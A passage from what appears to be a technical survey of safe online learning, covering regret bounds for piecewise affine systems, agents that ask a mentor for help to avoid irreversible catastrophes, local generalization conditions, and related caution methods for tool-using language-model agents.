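An agent that does not know the modes can try to learn them. Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake (2023), in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems*, study systems whose state space is divided into several regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, the next state is a linear function of the current state plus a constant, and this function can change abruptly at a boundary. The agent observes states but not regions. At each step it predicts the next state, and its regret is the sum of its squared errors compared with a predictor that knows the system.

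Without further assumptions, this is impossible even in one dimension with two regions. Block and colleagues prove that the regret can be at least T/2 after T steps. Suppose each new state lies at the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the boundary, and a coin flip decides which side of the boundary the state is on. Each observation halves the interval, so after 20 steps the agent knows the boundary to within about a millionth of the original range. It still has only an even chance of guessing the next state's side correctly.

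Noise can keep a system from landing too often near the boundaries between regions with different dynamics. Block and colleagues assume that, regardless of the history, the probability of landing within a distance δ of any given flat boundary is at most proportional to δ. Gaussian noise in every state variable and input satisfies this condition, with a constant that does not grow with the dimension. Their algorithm repeatedly fits the best piecewise model to the data and uses it to classify new states. Its regret is sublinear in the number of steps T and polynomial in the dimension. The theorem assumes access to a method that solves the fitting problem, which is intractable in the worst case, and requires the regions' dynamics to differ by some minimum amount.

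This guarantee holds for the real system, including its jumps, provided that the noise is actually present. As with mild smoothness, noise in the motors alone may not be enough.

The result is about prediction and allows rare errors near a boundary. With 1 mm of Gaussian noise, the object lands within 10 micrometres of the table's edge at most 0.8% of the time. An agent that knows the edge's position to within 10 micrometres therefore mispredicts few pushes, and its average error is small. But in a thousand pushes towards the edge, it could still mispredict eight on average, and some of those objects may fall to the floor.

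## Irreversible mistakes and asking for help

A regret bound limits the total reward an agent loses through mistakes, which is reassuring only if later success can make up for them. Ortner and Ryabko's bound for a single state dimension grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of steps. If each failure loses one unit of reward, this allows about 31,600 failures in a million steps. The average loss is about 3% per step and still falling, which counts as successful learning but would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

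### The second chance in regret proofs

Nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In episodic problems, the agent is reset to a starting state after each episode, however badly it ended. In a single long run, theorists usually assume that the agent can recover from anything it does. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *When to Ask for Help*, in which a robot arm pushes an object off a table and needs a person to put it back.

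When mistakes are irreversible, an agent cannot learn by trial and error alone, because it would find a hazard only by running into it. Safety certificates avoid this problem by relying on a safe starting set and a known Lipschitz constant. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a person for help.

### Payoffs as chances of survival

In their model, the agent observes an input x describing its situation at each step, then either picks one of finitely many actions or asks a mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) of action y is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore the product of the payoffs, which can be small even when their average is high. With a payoff of 0.999 at every step, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

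The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. When the agent asks for help, it learns the mentor's action for the current input and takes that action. The agent can learn only from these answers. It never observes a payoff, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, rather than the average per step, to go to zero as the number of steps T grows. The number of questions must also be sublinear in T, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. Although the agent cannot take back a risk, total regret can be smaller over a longer run because the agent knows T in advance and is more cautious from the first step when T is larger.

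Zero regret guarantees only that the agent does as well as the mentor. In the 2025 conference version, Plaut and colleagues compared the logarithms of the two products, which are the mentor's and the agent's survival probabilities. Using logarithms matters when both are unlikely to survive. If the mentor survives with probability 0.001 and the agent with probability 0.000001, the plain difference is below 0.001, while the logarithms differ by 6.9.

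### Local generalization

To decide when to ask, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: copying the mentor's action from a similar situation costs at most L times the distance between the situations. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, the condition is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all situations x and x′. An ordinary Lipschitz condition compares one action in two situations. This one compares two actions in the same situation.

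If the payoff of every action is Lipschitz with constant L and the mentor is optimal, local generalization holds with constant 2L.

1. In situation x′, the action m(x′) is at least as good as m(x), because the mentor is optimal there.
2. Moving from x′ to x changes the payoff of each action by at most L · D.
3. In situation x, the copied action m(x′) is therefore worse than m(x) by at most 2L · D. It cannot be better, because the mentor is optimal in x too.

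The argument fails for a suboptimal mentor. Suppose one action always has payoff 1 and another always has payoff 0.5, so both payoffs have a Lipschitz constant of zero. If the mentor takes the good action on the left of some line and the bad one on the right, copying the mentor's action from a state on one side to a state on the other changes the payoff by 0.5, however close the states are.

Conversely, local generalization can hold when the payoff is discontinuous, if the mentor is cautious. Suppose the robot that pushes an object towards the edge of a table can either push it 1 cm or stop. A push is disastrous if the object is within 1 cm of the edge and harmless otherwise. If the mentor stops pushing at 5 cm, the states where the mentor pushes are at least 4 cm from those where copying a push would do damage, so L is 25 per metre. If the mentor pushes right up to the 1 cm limit, L is infinite.

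### Failing beside a perfect mentor

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions, there are problems in which the mentor is certain to survive but the agent is almost certain not to. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the range of random inputs, from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is perfectly safe throughout. The other is perfectly safe only at the ends of the section, and its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as L allows. Since both payoffs equal 1 at every boundary, the coin flips can be independent without making either payoff jump. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others.

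For example, suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. If there are 10,000 sections, the agent asks no questions in at least 99% of them, and in those it chooses the wrong action about half the time. A wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 495,000 of them, so its probability of survival is about 4 in a million.

The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each mistake would reduce the agent's chance of survival so little that it would still be at least 61% even if the agent were wrong every time.

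All the payoffs in this construction are Lipschitz. The problem is hard because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, so the agent has too much to learn from too few answers.

A simple mentor does not help if local generalization fails. In the second impossibility result, the mentor takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The agent can ask about any input it meets, but with the same numbers, its 100 questions have at most a 1% chance of finding the right section among 10,000. About 100 inputs will land in that section, and the agent fails if it takes action 0 on any of them. If it guesses action 1 in a section it has not asked about, it almost certainly picks the wrong section and also fails.

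### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee by combining local generalization with a limit on the mentor's complexity. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and one of two conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The probability that an input lands in a region may be at most 1/σ times the region's share of the space.
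- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the inputs one by one can force on the best possible learner. The inputs can then be arbitrary.

A later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalizes the algorithm. For the first condition, each step goes as follows:

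1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the known class, and it uses these weights to propose an action.
2. It looks through its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the mentor took this same action.
3. If there is none within a distance ε, the agent asks, follows the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. At random steps it also asks in order to learn, and it lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.

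A nearby situation is evidence that an action is safe only if the mentor took the same action there. If the agent proposes to push an object that is 2 cm from the edge, the mentor's answer of "stop" when the object was 2.1 cm away is no evidence that pushing is safe.

The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance check limits the added risk from each mistake to Lε. For a one-dimensional input and a million steps, the algorithm asks about 31,600 random questions and sets ε to 0.001. The number of wrong proposed actions is then about 32 multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy class and σ. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001 · L. The distance check adds roughly a thousand questions per action, since stored situations at least 0.001 apart soon fill an interval of length 1.

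With VC dimension 1 and uniformly random inputs, the extra factor is about 11, so the bound on the added risk is about 0.36 · L. Even in this easy case, a million steps give a useful guarantee only if L is small.

Ignoring such factors, both the added risk and the share of steps with a question shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)) for an input with n dimensions.

| Dimension n | After a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
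|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 8 | 46% | 10^36 |

Under the rates in the first paper, the added risk is low, but the agent may ask for help often. For n = 1 and a million steps, the rates give an added risk of 1% and 100,000 questions, again ignoring constants.

### What the agent does not need to know

The algorithm never uses L and sets ε from T and n alone. As T grows, ε eventually becomes small enough for any finite L, but how long this takes depends on L. For the table with the cautious mentor, copying is safe over distances below 4 cm. For a run of a million steps, ε is 1 mm, well within this limit. For a run of a hundred steps, ε is 10 cm, and the agent might copy a push made 8 cm from the edge to an object half a centimetre from it.

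The first paper also gives a one-dimensional algorithm with explicit constants, for a mentor who changes action only a few times along the line. It handles arbitrary inputs, even though a policy with a single switching point already has infinite Littlestone dimension. The agent divides the line into intervals of length 1/G, asks once in each, and copies the answer for later inputs there. Once it has used an interval T/G times, it splits the interval in half. It keeps its stored answers and asks again only when an input lands in a half that has none. If the mentor's policy has at most S stretches with a constant action, and the inputs span a length W, then

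added risk ≤ 2LST/G²

number of questions ≤ (W + 4) · G

On a one-metre table, S is 2 and L is 25. To limit the added risk to 1% over a million steps, G must be 100,000, and the algorithm may then ask up to 500,000 questions. If L were 1, a fifth as many questions would be enough. The algorithm can run without knowing L, but whoever chooses G needs L to know how much risk they have accepted.

In this example, the bound is very cautious because the proof has to cover every mentor and payoff function with the same L. The intervals are a hundredth of a millimetre long, far shorter than the mentor's margin, so the agent never copies a fatal push.

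### From single decisions to MDPs

So far, the agent has only tried to avoid catastrophe. A useful agent also has to earn reward, and its actions determine which states it reaches. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues study MDPs in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. From the first state, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Some earlier analyses compare the agent with a good policy only in the states that the agent itself reaches. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because no action there could earn more. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret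 is T − 1.

Their proof turns the result about catastrophe into one about reward. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that measure how far the agent's states drift from the mentor's. If the total added risk is at most R, drifting into worse states costs at most R · T, since each step is worth at most 1. With R of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), the regret grows as

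T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ortner and Ryabko have the same exponent for problems in which every mistake is recoverable.

For n = 1, the regret is again T^(3/4), or about 31,600 after a million steps, but here it limits the probability of an early disaster. An agent that ruins everything at the first step, while the mentor earns full reward, loses nearly a million units, so the probability of this happening is at most about 3%. A disaster at the last step loses only one unit, so the reward bound alone hardly limits late failures. Limiting those requires the separate bound on catastrophe.

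Two earlier methods, by Maillard et al. (2019) and Kosoy (2019), also used a mentor in MDPs with irreversible actions. Both assume finitely many states and have regret bounds proportional to the number of states. They need no metric because, with enough time, an agent can ask about every state. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

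### Where the MDP result needs local generalization

The final theorem does not require rewards to be smooth. The agent departs from the mentor's action on only a few steps, and each departure lowers the immediate reward by at most one unit, however abruptly the reward changes.

The transitions do need it, in total variation distance:

TV(P(· | s, m(s)), P(· | s, m(s′))) ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where TV is the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions. This is a strong requirement. Where the mentor switches from pushing to stopping, 5 cm from the edge, one action moves the object by a centimetre and the other leaves it in place. The total variation distance between the outcomes is 1, and a random slip of a millimetre barely reduces it. Since two states on either side of the switching point can be arbitrarily close, no finite L works. The mentor's margin made L finite for the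 risk of a fall, but it does not help here, because the condition covers every difference between the outcomes, including harmless ones.

If the robot rounds positions to the nearest millimetre, neighbouring states are a millimetre apart and L is finite, at about 1,000 per metre. The other way to make L finite is to change how the distance between states is measured.

### A metric that makes everything Lipschitz

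Plaut and colleagues allow any numerical encoding of the agent's situation. In their example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, an encoding that records only size might violate local generalization. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to know only the distance from its current situation to the nearest relevant stored one, not the encoding itself.

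This freedom can make the assumption trivial. For the table, one could add a coordinate that is 0 where the mentor pushes and 1 where the mentor stops. Situations with different mentor actions are then at least 1 apart, so local generalization holds with L = 1 for any payoffs and transitions. But the added coordinate encodes the mentor's policy, which the agent was supposed to learn.

An even simpler metric, which requires no knowledge, sets the distance between any two distinct situations to 1. Every payoff between 0 and 1 is then Lipschitz with L = 1, including the crash indicator and the track with the hidden dip. Every mentor also satisfies local generalization. But nothing transfers between situations, because after a measurement in one, any payoff between 0 and 1 is still possible in all the others.

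The theorem remains true with this metric, but its guarantee is not useful. A million points at distance 1 from each other need n = 999,999 dimensions. With n that large, the algorithm sets ε just below 1, so the agent asks for help in every new situation. The formula for the number of questions, without its other factors, gives 999,993 in a million steps. If someone raised ε to 1, the agent would copy actions between any two situations, and a single copied action could be fatal.

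A small L is therefore informative only if the agent's situations are also close together. On the table, one stored answer covers several centimetres, so a few dozen answers per action cover the whole metre. Under the trivial metric, each answer covers only one position.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) finds a similar limit for an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. If every new input is far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible. When inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the paper's algorithm achieves sublinear regret by learning only where it can guarantee that an error will not be catastrophic.

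In practice, the distances would have to come from a program that detects unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume this detector is perfect and acknowledge that building one is a major open problem. If the detector gives a distance of 1 mm between two situations when the relevant distance is 10 cm, the loss from copying can be a hundred times larger than the proof's bound.

### Caution without a metric

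A Bayesian agent can judge how unfamiliar a situation is from its uncertainty about how the world works. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent with a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment and more weight to simpler ones. When this uncertainty makes it risky to pursue reward, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. Its regret relative to the best mentor is sublinear. Its own reward-seeking policy also avoids triggering any event with a short enough description until a mentor has triggered it.

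Here description length replaces the metric. The guarantee is weaker for a disaster that takes a long program to describe, and it no longer applies to a disaster once a mentor has caused it. The paper leaves computable approximations of the agent to future work.

Another approach is to estimate directly whether an action is reversible. The "Reversibility Shield" in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) learns to predict the discounted probability that the agent can return to its starting region, and it overrides any action whose predicted value is below a threshold. Because the value is discounted, it doesn't distinguish slow returns from risky ones. With γ = 0.99, a certain return that takes 100 steps scores 0.37, the same as an immediate return with a probability of 37%. The method also relies on an oracle that labels irreversible states during training, and its predictions for traps unlike any in the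 training data are extrapolations.

### Agents that act through text and software

For an agent that issues commands to software, an instruction to delete a test database and one to delete a live database can differ by a single word. If distance is the number of changed words, these situations are close together and L has to be very large. If every distinct text is equally far from every other, the metric is again the trivial one, and the agent will rarely see the same long text twice. A useful encoding would group texts by the consequences of acting on them. Plaut and colleagues concede that a suitable encoding may be hard to construct in general.

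The number of possible actions is another obstacle, because their extension to many actions multiplies the bounds on both regret and questions by that number. If each action is a 20-character command from an alphabet of 30, there are about 3 × 10^29 possible actions.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, 2025) tested a form of caution that needs no metric, in which agents are explicitly told to quit when they lack confidence. Across 12 large language models acting as tool-using agents in the ToolEmu test framework, this instruction raised safety scores by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and by 0.64 for proprietary models. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

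These results suggest that language models can recognize some dangerous situations without a formal measure of distance. But the results are averages over test cases, while Plaut and colleagues bound the probability of any catastrophe over a whole run. If an agent caused an irreparable error in 1% of its tasks even with the instruction to quit, it would have a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one.
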